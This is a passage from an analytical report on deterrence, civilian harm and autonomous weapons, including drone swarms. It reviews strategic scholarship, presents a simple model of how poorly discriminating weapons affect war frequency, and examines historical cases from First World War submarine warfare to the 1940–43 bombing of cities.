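Both remedies depend on assurance. A leader who expects to die whatever he does has little to fear from a threat against his cities, unless he cares what happens to them after his death. This limits the case for indiscriminate threats, which is strongest in peacetime, when the target still has something to protect.

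The United States currently forbids deliberate nuclear attacks on civilians, even in retaliation for a major attack on US territory. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) urged the government to reconsider this ban, partly to avoid an arms race against Russia and China together. A force built to destroy missiles has to grow whenever the enemy builds more of them, but a force that threatens cities doesn't, because the number of cities stays about the same.

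The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2024) replied that threatening cities would probably weaken deterrence, and that the United States would then need a hugely expensive expansion of its conventional forces. It also noted that Russia and China had begun expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024) goes further in favouring accurate weapons. It argues that advanced conventional missiles are more credible deterrents than nuclear weapons, because a government could at least try to use them within the laws of war.

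### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling had suggested a way to make a terrible threat believable without making it less terrible. Some threats are already believable. *Arms and Influence* gives the example of Churchill's vow to fight on the beaches, since nobody supposed that he had recalculated the night before whether this was the right policy. A threat that would mean losing one's own cities over a distant territory is much less convincing.

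No sane government would choose that war, but one might take a step that risks it, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and a disputed territory is worth 20 to one side and 5 to the other. Neither would deliberately fight for it. But a 1% risk of war is an average loss of 10 for each side, which the first side should be willing to accept and the second should not. If both understand this, the second backs down.

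A small garrison on an exposed border can create such a risk. It cannot stop an invasion, but an invader who kills its soldiers may set off a larger war. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, the defender can set up such a trip wire and wait indefinitely, leaving the next move to the other side. But an opponent may advance in steps too small to trigger it. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) thought the Russians would see a range of probabilities, rather than a trip wire that either works or doesn't.

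A weapon that nobody can recall fits this logic well. Threats often fail because the enemy expects the threatener to back down, and the user of such a weapon can't change their mind after launching it. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, cites Jeremy Straub's analysis of a standoff like mutual assured destruction in which the weapons are drone swarms that nobody can recall.

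The threat works only if the danger depends on what the enemy does. If a country stores drones near its border and programs them to launch when tanks cross, its neighbour has good reason to believe the threat and an easy way to stay safe. Drones already hunting over the neighbour's towns would endanger people there whatever the neighbour did and, like Leys's submarines, would go on killing after the dispute was settled.

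Leaving escalation to chance is also difficult. In most nuclear crises somebody has to decide whether to escalate, and if both leaders are thinking clearly, neither will. The risk then has to come from accidents, false warnings or officers with authority to fire, and no government can adjust that risk precisely. Autonomous weapons might make the risk more real, since a software error could cause escalation that nobody chose. But an enemy who doesn't know how often the software fails may assume that it won't.

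A government can also raise the risk by fighting harder. In Powell's formal model, a country that commits more military power improves its position but makes the conflict more likely to get out of hand. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to care more about the outcome, so a threat left to chance may keep a war small without preventing it. Seibt (2026) applies the idea to Taiwan but warns that it depends precariously on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

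### Drone swarms as a threat to cities

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that communicate and change their behaviour in response. He argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill on a large scale and cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. The software must distinguish a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, and even if it succeeds, the person with the rifle may be a farmer.

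This failing hardly matters for a threat against a city. War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction* makes a similar point about nuclear targeting, where better information helps strikes on military forces more than strikes on cities. Choussat (2026) expects drones that can threaten civilians indiscriminately to arrive well before drones that can hit hardened targets on a battlefield. A posting of the same essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, claims that nothing else in a shipping container, short of a nuclear weapon, could threaten a meaningful fraction of a major city. That claim overlooks biological weapons. Kallenborn recalls a US defense secretary holding up a five-pound bag of sugar to show how much anthrax could kill half of Washington.

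Swarms have some advantages over germs and nuclear warheads. They act faster than a disease, and a government can choose the size of the attack, from a handful of drones as a warning to hundreds of thousands against a city. Kallenborn thinks this choice would help the government control escalation. It could also keep most of its drones in reserve, which Schelling considered essential. But Kallenborn acknowledges in a shorter essay that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons.

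He concludes that they are likely to be "a poor strategic deterrent". A deterrent must be reliable, but a defender can counter them with machine guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming, nets or other drones. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear warhead.

Kallenborn's evidence in 2020 was thin and mixed. In one simulation, eight drones attacking an American destroyer scored about four hits, though jamming could cut that number considerably. In 2018, 13 plywood drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it stopped them all.

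The drone wars have since weakened the objection, at least when it comes to shooting drones down. Global Security Review's *The Swarm Matrix* (2026) compares a $4 million interceptor with the $2,000 to $20,000 drone it destroys. If a defender shot down 90% of 100,000 drones, 10,000 would still arrive. But that figure assumes each drone succeeds or fails independently, and drones in a swarm depend on shared software and radio links. An enemy who found a way to jam or deceive them might stop most of them at once. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* lists this vulnerability alongside the need for a strong industrial base. A government that demonstrates its swarm to make the threat believable also helps the enemy look for such weaknesses.

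*The Swarm Matrix* itself recommends "swarm deterrence" rather than threats against cities. Swarm deterrence is mostly deterrence by denial, in which a country makes drones faster than an invader can destroy them and so exhausts the invader's defences. The paper concedes that this does not replace a nuclear deterrent, and that a nuclear power facing conventional paralysis might use tactical nuclear weapons.

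Kallenborn also warns that a coding error could send a swarm against its owner's civilians, or into a third country that then joins the war. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, accept his classification and add that swarms are easier to transport safely and harder to detect than most weapons of mass destruction. Concealment would protect a swarm from a first strike, but it could also hide who launched an attack, and a threat of retaliation would not deter an attacker who expects to stay unidentified.

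### A model of rarer and worse wars

Poor discrimination may discourage an adversary from going to war but also remove its reason for restraint once a war has started. The following model, created for this report with invented numbers, shows how both can happen.

An adversary gains *V* by going to war and a further *G* by striking its enemy's cities. It loses *D* = 100 if its own civilians are hit. The chance of that is *qS* if it strikes cities and *qR* if it holds back. Staying at peace is worth zero. Once at war, the adversary holds back only if

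*G* < (*qS* − *qR*) × *D*.

This is the earlier comparison of *E* − *R* with *G*, with each harm written as a probability times a loss.

Let *G* = 40 and *qS* = 0.9. If the enemy has an accurate weapon, with *qR* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 80, which is more than 40, so the adversary spares cities and the war is worth *V* − 10. If the enemy has a poorly discriminating weapon, with *qR* = 0.7, the right-hand side is 20, so the adversary strikes and the war is worth *V* + 40 − 90, or *V* − 50.

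| | Accurate weapon (*qR* = 0.1) | Poor weapon (*qR* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| If *V* = 30 | +20: war, cities spared | −20: no war |
| If *V* = 60 | +50: war, cities spared | +10: war, cities attacked |

With *V* = 30, only the weapon with poor discrimination deters the war. With *V* = 60, neither weapon deters it, and only the one with poor discrimination leads to attacks on cities. Poor discrimination can therefore make wars less frequent but more destructive when they happen.

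Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which wars are likely. Suppose that *V* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A country with the accurate weapon then goes to war in nine out of ten crises, but the adversary never attacks its cities. A country with the poor weapon goes to war in five out of ten, and the adversary attacks its cities every time. The country is therefore better off with the poor weapon only if the attacks on its cities harm it less than 80% as much as the rest of the war does. That might be true of a country with excellent air defences, but it would not be true in a nuclear war.

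Inaccuracy also adds deterrence only up to a point. As *qR* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the adversary expects to suffer more in a war and needs a larger *V* to start one. Above 0.5 it intends to strike cities anyway, so its chance of being hit is *qS* and further inaccuracy adds no deterrence. A weapon with *qR* just below 0.5 would prevent almost all the wars that the poor weapon prevents, while still giving the adversary a reason to spare cities.

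The model leaves out anger and alliances. Civilian deaths may make revenge more attractive, which would raise *G*, and if *G* rose above 80, even the accurate weapon would not protect cities. The adversary has another reason not to strike cities if doing so would bring the other country's allies into the war, but those allies may be less willing to help a country whose drones keep killing civilians.

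Misperception could be more damaging to the case for the poor weapon, because the weapon prevents a war only if the adversary knows beforehand how poor it is. Governments usually describe their weapons as precise. An adversary with *V* = 30 that believed them would go to war expecting to gain 20. When it found out that *qR* was 0.7, it would start attacking cities and end up losing 20. The country with the poor weapon would suffer both the war and the attacks on its cities.

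Accidents in peacetime could reverse the result. In the model, the adversary's civilians are safe as long as it stays at peace. That assumption is reasonable for missiles in silos but not for armed drones patrolling a border or loitering over a disputed region. If the poor weapon had a 30% chance of hitting the adversary's civilians in peacetime, peace would be worth −30 to the adversary. With *V* = 30, war would be worth −20, so the adversary would fight.

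## Scholarship on autonomous weapons and stability

Most scholars who link autonomous weapons to instability worry about speed, proliferation and accidents. Civilian deaths come up mainly in a separate debate about law and ethics. SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), for example, shows broad agreement among its contributors that the main danger is a military that underestimates how brittle machine learning is, since software that works well in one environment may fail spectacularly in a slightly different one. However, the volume covers nuclear forces rather than drones used over towns.

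One reason for the gap is that some scholars expected these weapons to be used far from towns. Leys predicted in 2018 that armies would use them mostly where there were no civilians, partly because telling civilians from combatants is so hard. The drones of the 2020s have made that prediction look optimistic. Scholars can leave this difficulty out of a theory about rival navies in the South China Sea, but not out of one about war over cities. Discrimination still appears at several points in the literature, though the word sometimes has a different meaning.

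### Speed and the arms race

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to weaken crisis stability and start an unstable arms race, in which each side's new weapons push the other to build more.

Their argument about arms races starts from how easily the weapons spread. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, which other governments can watch for. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and it runs on parts that companies make for civilian markets. By 2017 the price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

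Discrimination affects how easily autonomous weapons spread because it is one of the hard parts of building them. Altmann and Sauer note that the United States and Israel were trying to build autonomous systems that comply with the laws of war, while less scrupulous governments could skip that work. In 2017 engineers could already make a remotely controlled drone fire by itself when simple software recognised a pattern. Altmann and Sauer expected terrorist groups to use such weapons indiscriminately. If they are right, the least discriminate weapons will spread most easily. But many of them will go to users whose promises of restraint nobody trusted anyway, so there is less assurance for the weapons to undermine.

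Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms of drones facing each other at close range could escalate a crisis. The control software would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and it might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame. They point to civilian software that has already spiraled out of control in a similar way. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped to crash the New York stock market until automatic trading halts stopped the fall. Rival armies have no outside authority that could stop their systems in the same way. During the Cold War, people caught several false alarms of nuclear attack, but they usually had at least ten minutes to check.

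The mechanism Altmann and Sauer describe does not require civilian deaths, since two swarms could start a war over an empty sea while hitting only each other. They therefore think that a code of conduct based on the laws of war would do nothing for strategic stability, and they want a ban instead. They concede that their mechanism does not operate when only one side has swarms. Poor discrimination can cause harm even then, because a government without drones can still respond to the deaths of its civilians with rockets.

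The step most open to doubt is that armies will hand control to software they cannot test in advance. Altmann and Sauer say armies have a reason to keep people involved, because the machines might destroy their own side's forces, but they expect competition to weaken that caution. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved too fast for humans to react, but he admitted that a less cautious rival might force it to reconsider.

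### Telling a nuclear missile from a conventional one

Discrimination matters most in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay in The National Interest by Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich. Haas argues that avoiding inadvertent escalation "requires accurate target discrimination". He uses "inadvertent" more narrowly than most writers do, for conventional attacks that unintentionally undermine an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The weapon therefore has to distinguish nuclear forces from conventional ones, and his argument hardly concerns civilians.

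Haas's example is China's DF-21 missile. The same organisation holds a nuclear version, a conventional version for land targets and another for ships, so an American aircraft hunting for anti-ship missiles might destroy nuclear ones. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the United States was disarming them and that they should fire their remaining nuclear missiles. Better cameras might not prevent this. Haas thinks that only up-to-date intelligence about which units hold which missiles could, and that fateful mistakes would remain possible even then.

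His case resembles the third link of the five-link claim, because in both the adversary decides that restraint will do it more harm than good. The stakes and pace differ, however. A government that loses civilians to indiscriminate drones can wait a month to see whether the strikes stop, but one that believes it is losing its deterrent may feel it has only hours to act. A drone can also pose either danger without the other. For example, one that never hits a bus might still destroy a nuclear launcher.

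Haas also expects the enemy to make discrimination harder on purpose. It could move launchers into busy city districts or next to dams and nuclear power stations, disguise weapons as protected sites, or make protected sites look like weapons. The same software would then discriminate less accurately than it would if the enemy did not use these tactics. The enemy would share responsibility for the resulting civilian deaths, though its public would probably blame whoever sent the aircraft.

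In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly fear that an autonomous weapon might strike part of a regional command network that also connects to the enemy's nuclear forces. They add that a third party could hack a weapon and redirect it to try to set two of its own rivals against each other. They treat these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and they know of no war that began by accident. Accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation.

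They also suggest that unreliability might help stability. Leaders who regard automation as unpredictable may avoid brinkmanship, while leaders who trust it too much may take risks they do not understand. Haas uses Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" to make a related point, that both sides may behave better if they fear losing control. But this would work only if leaders knew about the unreliability before the crisis.

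### Leys's imagined crises

Leys works through five invented crises between the United States and various opponents, and three of them bear on assurance and restraint.

Leys's mildest scenario takes place over contested islands in the South China Sea. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter and its four autonomous escorts. One escort judges the drone a threat to the pilot, is too close to shoot, and rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more unmanned patrols, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. Leys notes that Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 but barely reacted when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous", because leaders will send machines where they would not have risked people.

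The reassuring half of that conclusion depends on where the machines meet. A collision over open sea destroys only hardware, but people would die if the wreckage fell on a fishing boat or if the escort mistook an airliner for a threat. If the weapons discriminate poorly, a crisis would still be more likely, but the absence of deaths would no longer make it less dangerous.

In the Turkish jet scenario, where machine error gives Washington a way to avoid escalation, Leys suggests that American leaders could ask for inspections of the Russian system or a withdrawal of the batteries. But Turkey, not Washington, lost people on the jet, including several prominent politicians. A government whose towns are under drone attack is in Turkey's position and has more to forgive than Washington does.

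The ceasefire scenario, in which American submersibles sink a Chinese cruiser during peace talks, begins when an American drone fires on the radar of a Chinese air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have shown what each did. In the war that follows, the two countries wreck much of each other's satellite and command networks in the Pacific. Before its own network fails, the United States sends out the submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. After the cruiser sinks, American officials have to admit that they cannot stop the other submersibles until they restore their satellites.

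Leys contrasts these officials with Japan's government in 1945. Some Japanese soldiers on remote islands fought on long after the surrender because they had not heard about it or did not believe it. The surrender was still credible, since a stranded infantryman could do little harm. So an assurance can be credible despite some loss of control, depending on how much damage the uncontrolled forces can still do.

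The scenario also shows the difference between a wartime government's promise to stop fighting and a promise to spare towns while the fighting continues. The submersibles would have complied perfectly with a promise to spare towns, but they broke the ceasefire. A drone that confuses buses with army trucks but returns when ordered has the opposite fault. Its owner can honour a ceasefire by grounding it, but cannot credibly promise to spare towns while it is flying. The drone's fault is more serious for intrawar deterrence, while the submersibles' fault is more serious for ending a war.

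Horowitz and colleagues describe a nuclear version of the ceasefire problem. In 2018 Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing Status-6, or Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments would have to negotiate the end of a war while the warhead was on its way, and no American concession could turn it back, however accurate the weapon was. Horowitz and colleagues note that a recall function would help, but that radio works badly under water and a recall channel could also give hackers a way in.

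### Whether better weapons make war likelier

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They think this is optimistic, but adopt it to show that the weapons would still be dangerous. They argue that instability gets worse as the weapons improve, even if civilian deaths fall.

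Governments lose political support when their soldiers die, so a government that can replace soldiers with machines attacks more readily. A strong state can invade a weak one without much protest at home, and two strong states are more likely to get into small clashes, any of which might escalate. Altmann and Sauer make a similar argument. They conclude that the lack of casualties, the low price of small drones and the difficulty of stopping a swarm together give the advantage to the side that attacks first.

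This argument concerns the attacker's soldiers, but better discrimination can lower the barrier to war further. A government also loses support, at home and among its allies, when it kills foreign civilians. In another of his scenarios, a humanitarian intervention, Leys expects public approval of autonomous weapons to depend on whether they can tell civilians from military targets. A government whose machines spared its own soldiers and the other side's civilians would lose two of the usual reasons to stay out of a war. Opponents of the neutron bomb had a similar fear about a warhead that spared towns.

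Nobody has the data to tell whether civilians would be worse off if autonomous weapons made wars more frequent but less deadly for them. If better discrimination halved the civilian deaths in each war, the number of wars would have to double to cancel the gain. If it cut them by 90%, there would have to be ten times as many wars, which seems unlikely. But a single extra war between nuclear powers could outweigh all the lives saved.

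Simmons-Edler and colleagues also predict that a weaker state that cannot kill any of the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because these are the only ways left to make the attacker suffer. An adversary might therefore abandon restraint even though the weapons used against it spare its civilians. The five-link claim starts from poor discrimination, but by this argument excellent discrimination could lead to the same result if no soldiers accompany the machines. Their main remedy is for armies to keep significant numbers of people on the battlefield alongside the machines, so that the attacker still risks losing soldiers.

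Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, disputes the claim that states use force more readily when they expect fewer casualties. He points out that the United States could bomb almost any Caribbean state into surrender with hardly any losses and does not, so something other than casualties must be restraining it. Grenada, one of his examples, is an awkward choice because the United States invaded it in 1983. He also thinks the objection would apply equally to body armour and field hospitals, which reduce casualties too and which nobody wants to ban. Finally, he argues that if casualties could restrain aggressors, Russia's losses in Ukraine would already have ended the war.

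Wood's best example partly undermines his case. In 1993 nineteen American servicemen died during a peacekeeping mission in Somalia. Wood argues that those deaths left too little political will to stop the Rwandan genocide a year later, which killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. He concludes that autonomous weapons would make humanitarian interventions easier. But if the fear of a few deaths can prevent a good war, it can presumably prevent some bad ones too. Wood expects the extra wars to be almost entirely humanitarian because, he says, aggressors do not care about their own losses. However, even a ruler who doesn't care about casualties can run short of soldiers, and autonomous weapons would relieve that shortage.

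### Weapons as an option short of war

Wood's argument for autonomous weapons is that they give governments an option between doing nothing and going to war. In 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine arms but not troops, because they feared a war with Russia. Wood would add autonomous arms that need few operators. He thinks engineers could convert existing weapons such as the NLAW, a British and Swedish anti-tank missile that soldiers learn to use in less than a day. He thinks sending such weapons would always be less escalatory than sending troops, because they need no foreign crew. That seems right for anti-tank missiles on a battlefield, but it would be harder to maintain if the supplied weapons began killing Russian civilians.

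Wood also proposes using autonomous weapons along a border. A country could station machines there that attack only tanks, aircraft or ships, announce that they will fire on any enemy more than twenty kilometres inside its territory, and make them impossible to override. He compares them to a clearly marked minefield. An invader could not hope that the defender would lose its nerve, and soldiers who strayed a short way over the border would not be harmed.

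Like a minefield, the machines threaten nobody who stays away. If they distinguish poorly between soldiers and civilians, most of the civilians they kill will be the defender's own, which is a serious harm but gives the adversary no grievance. The weakness is that nobody can override the machines, even to let an invading army leave the zone after it has agreed to withdraw under a truce. A defender could fix this by letting commanders switch the machines off, but the invader might then hope again that the defender would lose its nerve.

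### Confidence and perception

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz gives less weight to weapons than to countries' confidence in their nuclear forces. He argues that the more a country trusts its second-strike force, the part of its nuclear arsenal that would survive an attack and could still retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways, such as automating its early-warning system. He writes that vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan, may be more tempted. He disagrees that competition will make armies reckless, because militaries want their systems to work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation.

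Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim, so he offers a theory of how trust in a new technology develops. People tend to trust it too much at first. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. He considers the early period the most dangerous. His examples include the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, whose crews had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

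He is writing about nuclear systems, but the theory extends easily to drones over towns. Commanders who trust new software too much will send it into streets it cannot handle. If they trust it too little, they may keep using less accurate shells after the software has become the safer choice. His argument about second-strike forces is harder to extend. It may explain why a nuclear power can absorb strikes on its cities without using nuclear weapons, as long as nobody threatens its arsenal. It does little to explain the behavior of a country such as Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and must have other reasons for any restraint it shows.

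Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technology, worry more about the people who make decisions. They cite psychological research finding that people depart from rational calculation in large and systematic ways, especially under time pressure. In one of their examples, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a Minnesota base set off alerts across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun, and an officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

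Arguments that treat restraint as a bargain, such as the comparison of *E* − *R* with *G*, assume leaders who estimate harms and weigh them. Leaders who rely on quick judgments may instead see a burning apartment block and decide that the enemy hit it on purpose. The slower pace of a drone war should at least give them time to reconsider. Trinkunas and Lin also observe that, when they wrote, the new weapons in the Russia-Ukraine war had not led to nuclear escalation, despite a Ukrainian campaign against Russian oil facilities. They and their contributors remain pessimistic about the short to medium term.

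Set side by side, the arguments disagree less about whether discrimination matters than about what the weapon must discriminate between.

| Source | Mechanism | Role of discrimination | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Sauer | Cheap weapons spread; swarms react faster than people can | Small: crude weapons are the easiest to build | Arms races and unstable crises |
| The National Interest | Weapons hit nuclear forces by mistake | Central, but between nuclear and conventional targets | Inadvertent escalation |
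| Horowitz and colleagues | Accidents, excessive trust, machine speed | Indirect: strikes on command systems | Uncertain, with large risks |
| Leys, collision | No pilots die | None, if no civilians are near | More crises, less dangerous ones |
| Leys, jet | Doubt about a malfunction | An error supplies the excuse | A way out for those who want one |
| Leys, ceasefire | Nobody can recall the weapon | None: it hits the right targets | Failed assurance, longer war |
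| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Fewer soldiers die, so attacking costs less | Better discrimination does not help | More wars; weaker states attack civilians |
| Wood | Arms replace troops; announced zones deter invaders | Easier against tanks and aircraft than against people | More options short of war |
| Horowitz | Insecure nuclear powers take risks with AI | Hardly any | Depends on second-strike confidence |
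| Trinkunas and Lin | Haste and bias distort judgment | Indirect: leaders misread what an attack was for | Less stability, at least for some years |

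## Historical cases

Governments had to decide how to respond to weapons that could not spare civilians long before software chose targets. German submarines in 1915, the bombers of 1940, the V-1 flying bomb of 1944 and the missiles of the Iran–Iraq War all killed civilians partly because their users could not make them more selective. Leaders whose citizens were attacked left notes, minutes and speeches that record what they believed about the weapon and, sometimes, why they held back.

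### German submarines, 1915–17

Under the "cruiser rules" of 1914, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine could do this only on the surface, where a single shell or ramming could destroy it. It had too few men to sail a captured ship into port and no room to take people aboard, so at best it left them in lifeboats. Britain made the rules harder to follow by arming merchant ships and rewarding crews that destroyed submarines. The German government blamed these measures in a reply to Washington, printed in a newspaper held by Utah Digital Newspapers, and wrote that its commanders were "no longer able to observe" the customary rules.

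In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. On 7 May a submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. A captain could hardly mistake a liner with four funnels for a warship. But from under water he could not inspect its cargo, which included rifle ammunition, or get nearly 2,000 people off before he fired, so he could only fire or let it go. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell 2025), a US Army War College paper that treats submarines as a precedent for autonomous weapons, takes the sinking as proof that submarines could not tell military targets from civilian ones, which isn't quite the right lesson.

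The American protest treated the submarine itself as the problem. Washington objected to the "practical impossibility" of using submarines against trade without disregarding fairness and humanity, in a passage reprinted in The Lusitania Resource's *U.S. Protest over the Sinking of the Lusitania*. In another passage, available from Austin Community College, it promised to hold Germany accountable for any violation of American rights, "intentional or incidental", so Germany could not expect to be excused for mistakes.

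President Woodrow Wilson then waited almost a year. On 24 March 1916 a submarine commander torpedoed the *Sussex*, a cross-Channel ferry he had mistaken for a minelayer, according to CCCOnline's *War on the Seas*, a textbook. At least 50 people died. Wilson (1916), in *Wilson on the Sussex Case*, told Congress that it was now a "demonstrated impossibility" to fight this kind of war lawfully. In the part of the address that appears in Teaching American History's *Responding to German Submarine Warfare*, he accepted that Germany had given its earlier assurances in good faith, but he had concluded that it was "unable to put any limits or restraints upon its warfare" against merchant ships. This is very close to the third link of the five-link claim, because Wilson had stopped relying on promises he thought were sincere.

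Wilson still did not abandon neutrality, his own form of restraint. He threatened to break off relations, and 1914-1918-online's *Sussex Pledge* describes how Germany gave way on 4 May 1916, promising to stop sinking merchant ships without warning. Its submarines were no better at sparing civilians than they had been in March, but the pledge could work because it governed how captains used them and because Americans could check it by watching which ships were sunk. It mostly held for nine months. Submarines still sank roughly 300,000 tons of shipping a month in late 1916, largely within the rules, so it had been too strong to call this a "practical impossibility".

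German leaders then deliberately abandoned the pledge. In the memorandum *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the Admiralty staff, urged them to attack all shipping as soon as possible. He declared that England would have to sue for peace "within five months", in the translation published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* calls this a guarantee of success by slide rule. German leaders expected the United States to enter the war but calculated that its help would come too late. *Germany's Policy of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 31 January 1917* (1917) reproduces the note that gave Washington one day's warning. The United States declared war on 6 April, after submarines had sunk several American ships and newspapers had published a secret German offer of an alliance to Mexico.

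The submarine's failings explain the long quarrel between Germany and the United States better than they explain the war. Germany had shown that it could restrain its submarines, and Wilson went to war after it chose not to. The failings still mattered because they forced Berlin to choose between sparing neutral passengers and cutting off Britain's trade. A surface fleet could have done both, but submarines could stop the trade only by sinking ships on sight. According to CCCOnline, Wilson had also made a threat during the Sussex crisis that he would have to carry out if the attacks resumed.

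Britain's own response looks more like a pretext, since the submarines gave it a legal argument for something it already wanted to do. In March 1915 it answered Germany's war zone by announcing that it would stop all German trade, including food, and called this a reprisal. But Britain had been tightening its blockade since the previous autumn, and Germany had called the war zone a reprisal for that.

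### Stray bombs and the turn to cities, 1940–42

For the first eight months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany mostly kept their bombers away from each other's cities. On 10 May 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies and later used the raid as a pretext for its own attacks on cities.

On the night of 24 August 1940, in an accident that historians argue about, German crews looking for targets outside the capital bombed central London, which Hitler had forbidden them to attack without his permission. British bombers flew to Berlin the next night. They did little damage, but a few nights later another raid killed about ten people. On 4 September Hitler promised a cheering crowd that he would raze British cities. Three days later more than 300 German bombers attacked London and killed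 over 400 people. The campaign that followed, the Blitz, had killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941.

The historian Richard Overy, in *The Bombing War* (2013), is among those who doubt that one navigational error led to the Blitz within two weeks. German air commanders had their own reasons for attacking London. They wanted to draw the remaining British fighters into battle before an invasion, and they wrongly believed few were left. On this account, Hitler's talk of vengeance was mainly for the public, and the raids on Berlin affected at most the timing of the Blitz.

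Churchill also needed little persuading. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), he had made the bombing of Germany a priority as minister of munitions in 1917, when German raids were killing hundreds of Londoners. On 3 September 1940, before the Blitz began, he wrote that bombers alone provided "the means of victory" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog). By then France had fallen, and Britain had hardly any other way to attack Germany.

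Yet "pretext" does not quite fit the British decision. On 20 July Churchill had asked his air minister to be ready to bomb Berlin the day after any raid on the centre of government in London. Lost German crews more or less met that condition by accident. Without their mistake, British bombers would probably still have gone to Berlin once the nights were longer. The accident determined the timing, and perhaps whether Hitler could present himself as the injured party.

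British crews were no better at finding their targets. In 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, compared what crews had reported with photographs taken as they bombed. Back to Normandy dates the photographs to June and July and his report to 18 August. Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was one in ten over the industrial Ruhr and one in fifteen under a new moon. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so an aircraft could meet Butt's standard and still bomb the wrong town. After raids on Cologne that year by 80 or 100 bombers, residents who counted the bombs guessed that three to five aircraft had come. They could not have worked out from such scattered bombing what the British were trying to hit or spare.

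Bottomley (1941), in *Letter, Norman Bottomley to Bomber Command, 9/7/41*, confirmed that the Royal Air Force's (RAF) main effort would go into weakening civilian morale and the transport system. This was nearly six weeks before the Butt Report showed how inaccurate RAF night bombing was, so the report alone does not explain the move to bombing whole cities. Senior officers already had reason to suspect that precise night bombing was failing, but they hadn't seen Butt's figures. The report removed the main argument for returning to precise bombing. In September 1941, according to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, RAF planners used the damage that German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. In February 1942 a new directive made the morale of industrial workers the primary target.

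In this case, poor discrimination caused harm in a way that the five-link claim leaves out. The government that owned the inaccurate weapon gave up its own restraint because it would otherwise have had to stop bombing or keep missing. A commander whose drones cannot find the depot in a town might likewise decide to attack the town instead.

British bombers burned the old town of Lübeck in March 1942, killing about 300 people, and Hitler ordered reprisals against historic English towns such as Bath and York. These raids killed about 1,600 people. The German government had abandoned its restraint, but it could not bomb Britain much more heavily because most of its bombers were fighting in Russia.

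By January 1943, Britain found it awkward to speak of reprisal. That month the Polish leader, General Sikorski, asked for large raids on non-military targets in retaliation for German atrocities. Churchill suggested dropping leaflets over Berlin to explain that a raid was a reprisal for the persecution of Poles and Jews. Portal (1943), in *Air Chief Portal's Note to Churchill on British Reprisal Bombings in Germany*, was attracted to the idea at first but then raised what he called formidable objections, beginning with the label "reprisal". If a reprisal is violence that a government had been withholding, as Schelling describes it, the label was also hard to believe, because Britain was already bombing Berlin when it could and the Germans could not have ended the raids by treating Poles better.

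### The V-1 and poison gas, 1944

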